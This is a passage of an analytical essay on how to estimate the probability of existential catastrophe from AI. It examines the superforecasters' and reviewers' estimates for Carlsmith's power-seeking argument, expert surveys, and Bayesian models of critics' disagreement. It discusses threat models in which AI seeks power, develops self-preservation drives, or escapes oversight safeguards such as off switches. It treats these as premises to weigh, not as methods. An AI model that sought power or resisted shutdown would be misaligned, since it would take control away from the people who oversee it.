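Carlsmith's report also had a larger set of reviewers. In September 2022, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts, to answer the same questions on their own. They then debated each other's views on a shared platform, and more superforecasters joined. Everyone could revise their answers until a final round in May 2023.

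| | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | Power-Seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product of medians | Median stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 67.5% | 85% | 50% | 30% | 13.5% | 76.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| May 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

In 2022, the product of the forecasters' median probabilities for the premises was about three times their median estimate of the overall risk, a gap in the same direction as for Carlsmith's own reviewers. By 2023 the gap had reversed, and the overall estimate was about five times the product. The forecasters had become more doubtful about each of the last three premises, yet their median estimate of the overall risk had gone up.

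People with consistent opinions could produce this reversal. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 10% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and a third gives 90% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying the medians gives 1%. But the forecasters' own probabilities for the conclusion are 1%, 9% and 9%, with a median of 9%. This can happen when most people doubt each premise but few doubt all of them. The superforecasters fit that description for the last three premises, whose 2023 medians were all below 50%.

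Inconsistent answers are another possible cause, and the 2022 data contain some. One of the AI experts put the overall risk at 5%, but that person's six answers multiply to about 0.007%. Another put it at 15%, with answers that multiply to about 0.4%. Both gave the same figure for Disempowerment as for the overall risk. They may have given the total chance of disempowerment when the question asked for the chance if the earlier premises were true. Multiplying such an answer by the earlier probabilities counts the same doubts twice and makes the product too low. Reluctance to give very high probabilities, which Carlsmith warned about, could also explain part of the gap. We can't tell how much each cause contributed without everyone's final answers.

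The superforecasters' doubts are much less scattered than those of the five skeptical reviewers. In 2022 only one of the 21 gave Disempowerment more than 50%, and only four gave Power-Seeking more than 50%. The 2023 medians imply about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, but only a 5% chance that such a failure would then permanently disempower humanity. If people judged the premises independently, this concentration of doubt would be evidence that Disempowerment is false, and a defender of the argument couldn't answer it by pointing out that skeptics disagree. But superforecasters share training and habits, such as relying on how often similar things have happened before, and those habits could mislead all of them about something unprecedented.

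The answers on Catastrophe are harder to interpret. Carlsmith considered it nearly certain that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, but in 2022 the superforecasters' probabilities for this premise ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Some may have thought that humans could live well without power, and others may have misread the question. Koçak and colleagues found that disagreements about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast were more about causes and predictions than about morals. The superforecasters' disagreement about this premise may be moral, but we can't tell from the numbers alone.

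The superforecasters' answers to a separate question gave a higher figure. They estimated a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070 and a 6% chance that, if it did, loss of control over it would cause extinction or drastically reduce humanity's prospects by 2200. Multiplying these gives a risk of 2.4%, which is compatible with 1% by 2070 because it covers another 130 years.

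### Why Carlsmith changed his mind only slightly

Carlsmith's original estimate was 5%, compared with the superforecasters' 1%, and he did not move far toward them. He wrote that the arguments in the reviews he had read so far had not persuaded him much. He was also unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where they have less of a track record, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does. He was even less inclined to defer on Catastrophe, since he regards that premise as substantially a matter of ethics.

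His third reason is sound but limited. Evidence should move people less if they expected it, and Carlsmith thought he would probably have predicted that the superforecasters' numbers would be lower than his own. But he accepted that even expected evidence should change his view somewhat. If higher numbers would have raised his estimate, lower numbers had to reduce it at least a little, and he reported becoming somewhat more skeptical of his own view.

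Some independent evidence supports his doubt about track records. Superforecasters were among those who most underestimated AI progress in Todd's comparison of forecasts with results. Forecasting contests also can't reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes a warning that forecasts on the prediction platform Metaculus are probably too optimistic because nobody would be around to lose points if humanity went extinct. This is less of a problem for the earlier premises, since people can check whether AI systems have become powerful or caused expensive accidents.

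His first reason is weaker. A good forecaster may be better at weighing considerations than at writing them down, so an unimpressive review could still contain a well-judged probability. Carlsmith acknowledged that much of the skill may lie in deciding how much weight each consideration deserves.

### What nine or twenty-one people can represent

Carlsmith's reviewers were a small group and not a random sample of people with views on AI risk. Their median also depends heavily on who is included. Removing Tarsney alone would raise it from 3.5% to 5.5%, and adding the overall estimates of the three reviewers with incomplete answers would lower it to about 2.8%. A conclusion about skeptics in general would require far more than the five skeptics in this group, one of whom, Thorstad, gives an estimate thousands of times smaller than anyone else's.

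The answers on Possibility are also out of date. Aschenbrenner, who gave it 25%, later wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that artificial general intelligence was plausible by 2027. If all nine reviewers raised Possibility to 95% and kept their other answers, multiplying the median answers for each premise would give 14%, while computing each reviewer's conclusion from their own answers and taking the median would give about 6%. The gap would remain. Most of the five skeptics' doubts would remain too, because only Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel among them had put Possibility below 50%. In reality, the reviewers would probably change other answers as well, since they would also learn something about how easy powerful AI is to control from how it came about.

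### Newer surveys

More recent surveys are larger but don't ask about the six premises, and most ask only about the conclusion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares AI models with 1,321 AI researchers who answered a question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment in a 2023 survey. The researchers' median was 5% and their average 16.2%, so even with more than a thousand people, using the average instead of the median more than triples the result. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

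Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their answers shouldn't count as 241 additional opinions, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, including published surveys of experts. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk didn't ask them about separate premises, but in 88% of answers at default settings, they named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

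The Forecasting Research Institute comes closer to asking about a premise. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

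These conditional forecasts separate doubts about capability from other doubts. Since the risk is five times as high in the rapid scenario, much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe could come from disagreement about the pace of progress. But even supposing that very capable AI arrives by 2030, the median expert sees a 90% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe this century. The experts' main reasons for calm must therefore concern later steps, and some of them expected warning events to lead to protective rules in time. The figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity need not be existential, and machines could disempower everyone without killing that many people.

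*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the closest thing to a recent survey of the individual steps. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and 111 of them rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Before reading anything from Field about AI safety, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. About half (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

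These ratings show which doubts go together, but they can't be multiplied like Carlsmith's probabilities, because they aren't probabilities and none is conditional on the others. People who think AIs will be mere tools also tend to think that humans can switch them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view and contrasts it with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view. Supporters of the second view expect AIs to develop their own drives, and they put more weight on safety research.

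If each skeptic had a different objection, far more people would think the risks overstated than would endorse any one objection. In this survey, 43% considered catastrophic risks overstated and 42% endorsed the most popular of the three objections. The closeness of these shares is consistent with skeptics tending to hold several doubts at once, as LeCun does. The evidence is limited, because only 10% of those invited responded and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program. Some of the links between doubts are also weak. Field counted any correlation of at least 0.25 out of 1 as a link, so many respondents must hold one of these doubts without the others.

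## What the testimony of independent critics is worth

A listener who knows what the critics think can use Bayes's rule to calculate exactly how far to change their own mind, once they have settled how reliable the critics are and how the critics' mistakes are related. The three imagined critics, each of whom denies one premise and accepts the other two, are a convenient test case.

### From 12.5% to 51%

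Suppose the listener starts with 50% credence in each premise and treats the premises as independent. Their initial credence that all three are true is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Suppose also that each critic has an 80% chance of judging each premise correctly, whether it is true or false, and that errors are independent across critics and premises.

An acceptance is four times as probable if the premise is true (0.8) as if it is false (0.2), so its likelihood ratio is 4. A denial has a ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The plateau critic denies that powerful AI will come, and the other two accept it. The listener started with even odds, so for this premise:

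new odds = 1 × 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%. The other two premises also have one denial and two acceptances each, so their probabilities are 80% too, and the probability of the whole argument is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. That is about four times its probability before the critics' testimony, even though all three critics reject the argument.

Now suppose each of the three critics denies a different premise and has no opinion on the others. Each denial lowers that premise's probability from 50% to 20%, so the probability that all three premises are true falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

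If the listener hears only that all three critics reject the argument, the calculation has to cover every combination of true and false premises. A critic accepts the argument only by accepting all three premises, which happens 51.2% of the time if all are true and less often if any are false.

| False premises | Starting probability | One critic rejects the argument | All three reject it | Starting probability × all three reject |
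|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 | 0.116 | 0.015 |
| One | 0.375 | 1 − 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.872 | 0.663 | 0.249 |
| Two | 0.375 | 1 − 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.968 | 0.907 | 0.340 |
| Three | 0.125 | 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 | 0.976 | 0.122 |

The last column adds up to about 0.725, and the row with no false premises contributes 0.0145 of that before rounding. The probability that all the premises are true is therefore 0.0145/0.725, or 2%.

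If all three critics deny the same premise and accept the other two, the odds on the denied premise are 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 to 64, which is a probability of about 1.5%. The odds on each of the other two are 64 to 1, or about 98.5%. The probability that all three premises are true is then about 1.5%.

The large rise in the crossed case requires at least three premises. With two premises and two opposed critics, each premise gets one denial and one acceptance, which cancel (1/4 × 4 = 1), so both premises stay at 50% and the argument stays at 25%. With more premises and one critic denying each, the rise becomes implausibly large. If six critics each deny a different one of six premises, every premise gets one denial and five acceptances, and the argument goes from 1.6% to 98%. A listener who becomes nearly certain of an argument because six people said it fails has good reason to check the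 model's assumptions.

### Affirming, granting and not considering

The value of independent critics' testimony depends mostly on what they think of the premises they don't attack. A critic who says "powerful AI is coming, but it will be harmless" affirms the first premise, that powerful AI is coming. A critic who says "even if powerful AI came, it would be harmless" only grants that premise for the sake of argument. They could be just as likely to say this if they thought the premise false, so the statement has a likelihood ratio of about one on the premise. A critic who has never thought about the premise provides no evidence on it.

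Between these cases, the result depends on how strongly a concession supports a premise. If each concession has a likelihood ratio of a, a premise with one denial and two concessions has odds of a²/4. The argument therefore becomes more probable only if a is above 2, meaning that critics are more than twice as likely to concede a true premise as a false one. If a is 1.5, the argument's probability falls to about 5%. In a six-premise argument, each premise gets five concessions, so a ratio of 1.32 is enough to raise the argument's probability.

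Real critics explicitly accept few of the premises they don't attack. The earlier table of eight positions has 48 entries, one for each critic and premise. Critics reject or doubt the premise in 12 entries, accept it in 7, and leave it open or don't mention it in 29. One of the 7, Belrose and Pope's acceptance of Possibility, may be only for the sake of argument. Marcus's statement that alignment is really hard is worth more, since he was criticizing a book that relies on this point and had no need to concede it. Overall, though, the record looks much more like the case where critics are silent about the premises they don't attack than the case where they affirm them.

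What critics leave out can still be informative. Suppose each critic has judged all three premises but writes about only one of those they deny, picked at random. If a critic names the first premise, that is some evidence that they accept the others, since otherwise they might have named one of those. The argument's probability falls to 3.8% if the three critics name different premises, and to 0.9% if they all name the same one. A listener who knows only that critics attack different premises should therefore think somewhat better of the argument than if they all attacked the same one, but still worse of it than before any of them spoke.

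### Critics chosen because they differ

Any two of the imagined critics agree about only one premise in three. Two critics who guessed by tossing coins would agree half the time, and two independent critics with a competence of 0.8 would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). In the model, the chance that three critics each deny exactly one premise, and a different one each, is about 0.3%. If the critics are guessing, it is 1.2%. Guessing critics are therefore four times as likely as competent ones to produce the pattern that seemed to raise the argument's probability to 51%.

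More plausibly, someone chose the critics because they differ. The imagined critics were invented to differ, and an author or debate organizer who wants to show the range of skeptical opinion will pick real critics the same way. Under the model's assumptions, each of the three types makes up at least 0.8% of all critics, whichever premises are true. Anyone who searches a pool of a thousand will almost certainly find all three, so finding them is no evidence about the argument, and its probability stays at 12.5%.

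Knowing how common each type of critic is would help a listener judge which premises are true. If all three premises were true, 51% of people in the model would accept the whole argument and 13% would be critics of each type. If only the second premise were false, 51% would be alignment critics and about 3% would be plateau critics. A listener who has met one critic of each type can't tell which of these situations is the real one.

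The nine reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave complete answers allow a rough check on how much real critics agree. If a probability above 50% counts as acceptance and one below 50% as denial, leaving out answers of exactly 50%, pairs of reviewers agree in 62% of comparisons. If the reviewers were independent and equally competent, that rate would imply a competence of about 0.74. Among the five with the lowest overall estimates, the rate is 55%, which would imply about 0.66. Part of that drop probably comes from selection again, since people with low overall estimates have each found something to deny. With a competence of 0.66, three crossed critics would raise the argument's probability only to about 29%.

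Even these competence figures may be generous, because people can also agree for reasons that have nothing to do with being right.

### Shared sources

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Hearing the followers repeat the guru's opinion should not move a listener who has already heard the guru, and Goldman shows why with likelihood ratios. When X and Y both believe a claim H, the ratio for the two opinions together is

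P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false) × P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)

If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees with X whether or not H is true, so the second fraction is one and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same holds if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether or not H is true. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

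If, for each premise, the two critics who accept it both took it from the same popular book, their acceptances count as one. That cancels the third critic's denial, so the probability of each premise stays at 50% and that of the argument at 12.5%. The argument rises to 51% only if the second acceptance of each premise counts separately. If the listener has also read the book and already allowed for it, neither acceptance adds anything and the argument falls to 0.8%.

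Critics are also more likely to be repeating someone else's view when they accept a claim than when they deny one. A person who publicly denies that machines will be dangerous has usually thought about that question, but may have learned from the news to expect powerful machines.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has challenged the view that a dependent opinion adds nothing. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her objection with the example of a student, Chad, who copies an exam answer from another student, Beth. If Chad checks the answer, or at least considers whether Beth is good at logic, his agreement seems to count for something. If he copies blindly, Lackey says, he isn't Beth's equal as a thinker, so no special principle about dependence is needed to explain why his opinion is worthless.

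Barnett agrees with her about the student who checks but argues that dependence still matters. He imagines millions of people who judge the sex of chicks by how they strut and one person who judges it by their head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. If the millions say that a bird is male and the one person says it is female, an onlooker should consider the two equally likely. The millions may be perfectly rational and may never have met, but they were certain to agree. Barnett's test for dependence is whether the listener could have predicted one person's opinion from another's.

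Agreement is worth more when the second person has checked the answer, because it is then less predictable. If Beth is right five times out of six, her answer alone deserves 83% confidence. If Chad checks it, and he catches half of her mistakes and never turns a right answer into a wrong one, an answer they share deserves 91%. If he were as good as Beth and had worked out the answer independently, it would deserve 96%. A critic who has studied the case for a premise and tried to break it is like Chad checking Beth's answer. A hundred critics who all reason that earlier technology scares came to nothing are more like the people watching the strut.

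In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann add that independent witnesses must each report on a separate fact, as well as not having conferred. If one witness saw a murderer in a butler's jacket, and two others saw only the same jacket but reported what they inferred from it, the three reports are worth little more than one. A single critic can also draw several objections from one observation. Someone who thinks that language models merely imitate text may infer both that powerful AI isn't coming and that machines will have no goals of their own. If the observation is mistaken, both objections are undermined.

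Whole sets of opinions can also spread through groups. Stockholm University's *Polarization* (2026) describes a model in which logically unrelated issues become linked only because people trust sources who already think roughly as they do. This could explain some of the clusters of doubts in Field's survey, although some of those doubts are also logically connected. If such trust explains part of a cluster, a member's views on six premises are worth less than six separate judgments.

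Shared interests can have the same effect as shared sources. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organizations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because an outsider who asks for a second opinion will get the same bias again. AI researchers could have such a bias about whether their own work is dangerous, and people whose careers depend on preventing catastrophes could have the opposite one.

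Dependence can also make agreement more valuable. Barnett points out that two reliable people with complementary skills will agree less often than independent people would, and will seldom agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the three critics' strengths were so complementary that no two of them were ever wrong about the same premise. Every premise that two of them accepted would then have to be true, and the argument would certainly be sound. But a listener would need to see the critics' record on other questions before believing that their strengths were this complementary, because their low rate of agreement on these three premises could equally well come from selection or guesswork.

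### When the critics' reliability is unknown

A listener rarely knows how competent a critic is, but the critics' reports are evidence about their competence. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann model an instrument whose user doesn't know whether it always gives the right result or gives results at random.

Suppose the listener gives each of the three critics a 50% chance of being always right and otherwise assumes that they toss a coin for each premise. Any two of the critics contradict each other on two premises, so at most one of them can be always right. That leaves two possibilities:

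- All three toss coins. The chance of this is 1/8, and the chance that they then produce these three positions is 1/8 × 1/8 × 1/8, which gives 1/4096 in total.
- Exactly one is always right. The chance of this is 3/8. The truth must match that critic's position (1/8), and the other two must produce theirs by luck (1/8 × 1/8), which gives 3/4096.

The odds are therefore 3 to 1 that one of the three critics is always right, in which case the premise that critic denies is false. The argument can be sound only if all three critics toss coins, which now has a probability of 25%. Even then, the argument would have only a 12.5% chance of being sound, so its overall probability falls to 3.1%. The listener's trust in each critic also falls, from 50% to 25%.

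The same three positions thus raise the probability that the argument is sound to 51% under one assumption about the critics and lower it to 3% under another. The argument can be sound only if all of these critics are mistaken, which is easy to believe of people who are right 80% of the time and impossible for people who are always right.

A middle course is to assume that each critic is equally likely to have a competence of 0.8 or to guess at random. The argument's probability then rises only to 17%, and the probability that any given critic is competent falls from 50% to 40%. If all three had denied the same premise and accepted the rest, the argument's probability would have fallen to 5%, and each critic's probability of being competent would have risen to 73%. Critics who deny different premises contradict each other, which makes each of them less credible and weakens their support for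 the premises they accept. Giving every critic the average competence of 0.65 ignores this effect and puts the argument's probability at 27%.

A bad critic may also be consistently biased rather than answering as if by coin toss. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) contrasts Bovens and Hartmann's approach with that of Claveau, who models an unreliable source as having a fixed bias. A biased critic might deny the same premise whatever the facts were, because it has always seemed silly to them. If half of all critics are like this, divided equally among the three types, and the other half have a competence of 0.8, the three critics raise the argument's probability only from 12.5% to 14%. A critic who settled on a verdict first and found a reason later would be similarly uninformative about the premises.

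Schubert and Olsson (2013), in *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning*, describe three witness statements that can't all be true, although any two of them support each other. A listener who trusted the witnesses at first should trust them less, because at least one statement is false, but a listener who had little trust in them should trust them more, because there is now a good chance that two of the statements are true. The complete positions of any two of the three AI critics contradict each other, so if each critic is either always right or answering by coin toss, the listener's trust should fall whatever its starting level. Their objections alone are compatible, so if each critic had denied one premise and said nothing about the others, the listener would have had no reason to trust them less.

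A critic can also lose credibility by objecting too much. Bovens and Hartmann found that a second favorable result from the same doubtful instrument can lower confidence in a hypothesis. Suppose a listener gives a 50% chance that the case for AI risk is badly reasoned. Each step has a 30% chance of being flawed if the case is badly reasoned and a 10% chance if it isn't. The listener thinks a critic has a 20% chance of being a good judge, and otherwise objects to 90% of everything. The critic's first objection raises the listener's suspicion of the case to 51.3%, but a second objection, to another step, lowers it to 50.6%, because the listener is now more inclined to think that the critic objects to almost everything.

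Judging critics by how plausible they sound is dangerous, because a listener who already doubts that powerful AI is coming will find the plateau critic sensible, trust that critic more, and then become more doubtful. *Why Bayesian agents polarize* describes simulations by Olsson in which ideally rational agents updated both their opinions and their trust in each other, and ended up polarized under various plausible conditions. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn distinguish models that base trust on the listener's own beliefs from models that base it on outcomes, and call some recent results for Olsson's belief-based model "disastrous". Outcomes are the safer guide where they exist. Listeners can now check the record of AI capability forecasts, as Todd did, but nobody has a record of predicting the goals of machines far more capable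 than people.

### Whether the critics are one another's peers

So far the listener has been an outsider, but the critics can also hear each other. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the equal weight view, that people should give an epistemic peer's opinion as much weight as their own. A person counts someone as a peer on a question if, before thinking it through, they expect that each would be equally likely to be wrong if the two disagreed.

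In Elga's argument, two friends judge a series of horse races and consider themselves equally good at it. Suppose one friend were entitled to 70% confidence in their own verdict whenever the two disagreed. After many disagreements, that friend could conclude that they were a much better judge than the other, without ever learning who won a race. Elga considers this absurd, so he thinks each friend should be 50% confident in their own verdict when they disagree.

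If the three AI critics were peers on every premise, with a competence of 0.8 and independent errors, then on this view the plateau critic should become 80% confident that powerful AI will come, because the other two critics believe it will. The alignment and oversight critics should become equally confident in the premises they deny. All three would then give the argument a probability of 51%, so none of them would still reject it.

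The critics could resist by claiming special expertise on the premises they deny. Suppose each critic has a competence of 0.95 on the premise they deny and 0.8 on the others. A specialist's denial then has a likelihood ratio of 1/19, which slightly outweighs two acceptances from non-specialists (4 × 4 = 16). Each premise falls to about 46% and the argument to just under 10%. A denial outweighs the two acceptances only if the specialist's competence exceeds about 0.94, which is a strong claim to make about machines that nobody has built.

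Elga himself argues that the equal weight view doesn't force people to suspend judgment on every controversial question, because most of these questions are connected to other disputed ones. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have also argued about related questions, such as whether humans have souls and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of them. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it and doesn't count her as a peer.

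The questions AI critics disagree about are also connected. An alignment critic who thinks, as Thorstad does, that language models understand morality will put little trust in a plateau critic's opinions about machine goals if the plateau critic thinks the models understand nothing. So the alignment critic can keep denying that powerful AI would be hostile, even though the plateau critic accepts it. Critics who agree about how today's systems work and differ on only one premise have no such reason to discount each other, and Elga's view would require each to give real weight to the other's opinion.

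One objection to Elga's view is that it would have people listen only to those who already agree with them. He replies that people should still consider opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view requires more deference than most people show. The reply is fair, but if trusting like-minded people is enough to tie unrelated opinions together, as the Stockholm model suggests, then someone's agreement with Ann on neighboring questions may show only that they belong to her camp. Ann would then be treating membership of her own camp as a sign of good judgment.

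An outside listener can avoid some of this by deciding how far to trust each critic on each premise before hearing their verdicts, based on the critic's training, past predictions and familiarity with the evidence. Elga's rule allows this trust to vary by subject. A capability specialist's confident remark that nobody could stop a hostile machine would then have a likelihood ratio close to one, even if the same person's denial of Possibility deserved a lot of weight.

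## The chance that at least one objection is right

A skeptic can admit that each objection to the case for AI risk is probably wrong and still think that the case probably fails. A conjunctive argument needs all of its premises, so critics need only one good objection between them. The political writer Richard Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, turned this into a calculation. If there are ten objections and each has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is

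1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 = 0.89

Hanania then lists eight objections that don't sound crazy to him, with probabilities that he says he made up:

| Objection | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extra intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns | 25% |
| Alignment turns out to be fairly trivial | 30% |
| AI seeks power only if someone programs it to | 25% |
| AI will simply be benevolent | 10% |
| AI will find it useful to negotiate with people and keep them around | 10% |
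| Superintelligent AIs will hold one another in check | 10% |
| AI research will stagnate indefinitely | 35% |
| "Intelligence" is really a set of separate abilities | 35% |

The same formula gives an 88% chance that at least one of these is true, which leaves a 12% chance that humanity ends. Hanania multiplies the 12% by 60% for the chance that people could do anything about it, and by 60% again for the chance that politics would let them, which gives 4%. Those last two steps affect whether the problem is worth working on, but they don't make the danger any less likely.

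### Anywhere from 35% to 100%

The formula is correct only if the objections are independent, and Hanania gives no reason to think they are. Without that assumption, the chance that at least one is true can't be lower than the probability of the most likely objection or higher than the sum of all the probabilities (or 100%, if the sum is larger). The most likely objections on the list each have a probability of 35%, and the eight probabilities add up to 180%, so the chance could be anything from 35% to 100%.

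The chance that at least one objection is right would be 35% if one of the likeliest objections were true whenever any of the others was. It would be 100% if at least one objection were true in every possible future. Hanania's probabilities for the eight objections add up to 180%, so anyone who accepts his numbers has to believe that some of the objections could be true together, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 100%.

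Hanania acknowledges that some of the objections overlap. The third may be a special case of the second, since alignment would be trivial if AI never sought power unless someone programmed it to. He also finds the first and the last conceptually close. If we drop the third, the chance that at least one objection is right falls from 88% to 84%. If we also treat the first as a special case of the last, it falls to 78%. The pessimists' chance of being right then rises from 12% to 22%, even though the probability of each individual objection is unchanged.

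He replies that there are more ways to split objections than to merge them, and that spelling out the different ways of solving alignment would make the pessimists' case look worse. It shouldn't, because listing the ways alignment could be easy doesn't change the chance that it is easy. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% chance that alignment is easy, then lists three ways it could be easy and gives each 15%. The formula puts the chance at 39%, so either the 30% was too low or the 15% estimates were too high.

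The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that anyone can make an event look likely by dividing it into many alternatives and slightly overestimating each one, because people find moderate probabilities reasonable. If Hanania's ten hypothetical objections should have been given 10% each instead of 20%, the chance that at least one was true would fall from 89% to 65%. A commenter on Hanania's essay used the same reasoning to argue for the opposite conclusion, since AI could kill everyone in many ways and only one of them has to happen. Ten ways at 20% each would make doom 89% likely, which can't be right if survival is also 89% likely.

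The calculation also assumes that any true objection is enough to save humanity, but several on the list might not be. Hanania writes that rivalry among superintelligent AIs could create dangers as well as opportunities, and even if AI seeks power only when programmed to, someone might program it that way. If each true objection independently had a 70% chance of being enough, the chance of safety would fall from 88% to 75%. But Hanania's list isn't complete, and he expects that objections he hasn't thought of would lower the risk.

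### Why contradictory objections look more threatening

Suppose critics raise three objections and a listener gives each a 30% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is true depends on how they are related:

| Relation between the objections | Chance that at least one is true |
|---|---|
| All three are true in exactly the same cases | 30% |
| Independent | 66% |
| Mutually exclusive | 90% |

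The table shows that critics threaten an argument more when they contradict one another, though most people would expect the opposite. The average number of true objections is 0.9 in all three rows. When the objections are independent, two are true 19% of the time and all three 3% of the time, but the extra ones make no difference because one true objection is enough to defeat the argument. Objections that exclude one another never overlap, so each adds its full probability to the chance that at least one is true. Crossed objections can overlap, so the last row doesn't apply to them.

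The comparison also holds each credence at 30%, which is hard to justify. Three contradictory objections at 30% each leave only 10% for the possibility that the argument is sound, so the listener must already have doubted it heavily. A listener who is 50% confident in the argument has only the other 50% to divide among all the contradictory objections, however many there are. To give a fourth such objection any credence, the listener has to lower their credence in the first three or in the argument.

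The chance that at least one objection is right also depends on what the critics think of one another's objections. Suppose the listener arrived at 30% for each objection by listening only to the critic who raised it, then learns that the other two critics have separate grounds for thinking it false. If each denial halves the odds that an objection is true, the two denials lower them from 3:7 to 3:28, a probability of about 10%. The chance that at least one of the three independent objections is true then falls from 66% to 26%.

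When the three objections contradict one another, the listener compares four possibilities, one for each objection being true and one for none being true. Two denials of each objection reduce its weight from 0.3 to 0.075, while the weight of "none" stays at 0.1. The chance that one of the objections is true therefore falls from 90% to 0.225/0.325, or 69%. Contradictory objections are still the greater threat to the argument, but its chance of surviving them has roughly tripled, from 10% to 31%.

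If a critic rejects a rival objection only because it contradicts their own, the rejection gives the listener no new information. But if two objections are compatible and each critic still rejects the other's, their rejections can be evidence, and a calculation like Hanania's leaves it out.

### Four survival stories in sequence

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne avoid counting overlaps twice by taking their four survival stories in order: technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. They illustrate the method with a castaway who needs a boat from either of two companies. To work out the chance of rescue, the castaway should ask how likely the first company is to send a boat, and then how likely the second is to send one if the first doesn't. Whether both boats might come makes no difference. For the four stories, this gives

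P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails | technical plateau fails) × P(alignment fails | both plateaus fail) × P(oversight fails | the other three fail)

Multiplying conditional probabilities doesn't require assuming independence, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes about a similar calculation. This method would also fix Hanania's list. If AI that never seeks power unprompted is just one way for alignment to be trivial, then its probability is zero given that alignment isn't trivial, so it doesn't affect the result.

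A listener who gives each of three contradictory objections a 30% chance of being right must raise the second to 43% if the first is false, and the third to 75% if the first two are false. Someone who wouldn't put that much trust in the third objection after seeing the first two fail doesn't really give all three 30%.

Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, a far longer period than Carlsmith's. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to control their own destiny as destruction, but not a world in which AI governs and otherwise leaves people free. They raise a separate challenge to each story:

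- Technical plateau: AI could help to improve AI, and even millions of systems with roughly human intelligence could be dangerous if they ran the economy and the weapons.
- Cultural plateau: the whole world would have to agree on a ban, although every country and company has a reason to keep going.
- Alignment: scarce resources and humanity's own plans to control AI give the systems reasons for conflict.
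- Oversight: every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human operator or an off switch, and small risks accumulate. A risk of 0.1% a year, for example, comes to 63% over a thousand years.

They then calculate the risk for five imaginary people, whose probabilities for each story assume that the earlier ones have failed:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
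|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each story nine times the pessimist's probability, and the pessimist ends up with a risk of destruction 6,561 times as high. (The paper mistakenly describes this as the ratio of their chances of survival, which is less than three.)

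Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "at least 5%". They argue that if the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, keeping the risk below 5% requires at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight would succeed. They call this a strong attitude, but it is less strong than it sounds, because someone who gives alignment a 50% chance, and oversight a 50% chance if alignment fails, already has 75% confidence that one of them would succeed.

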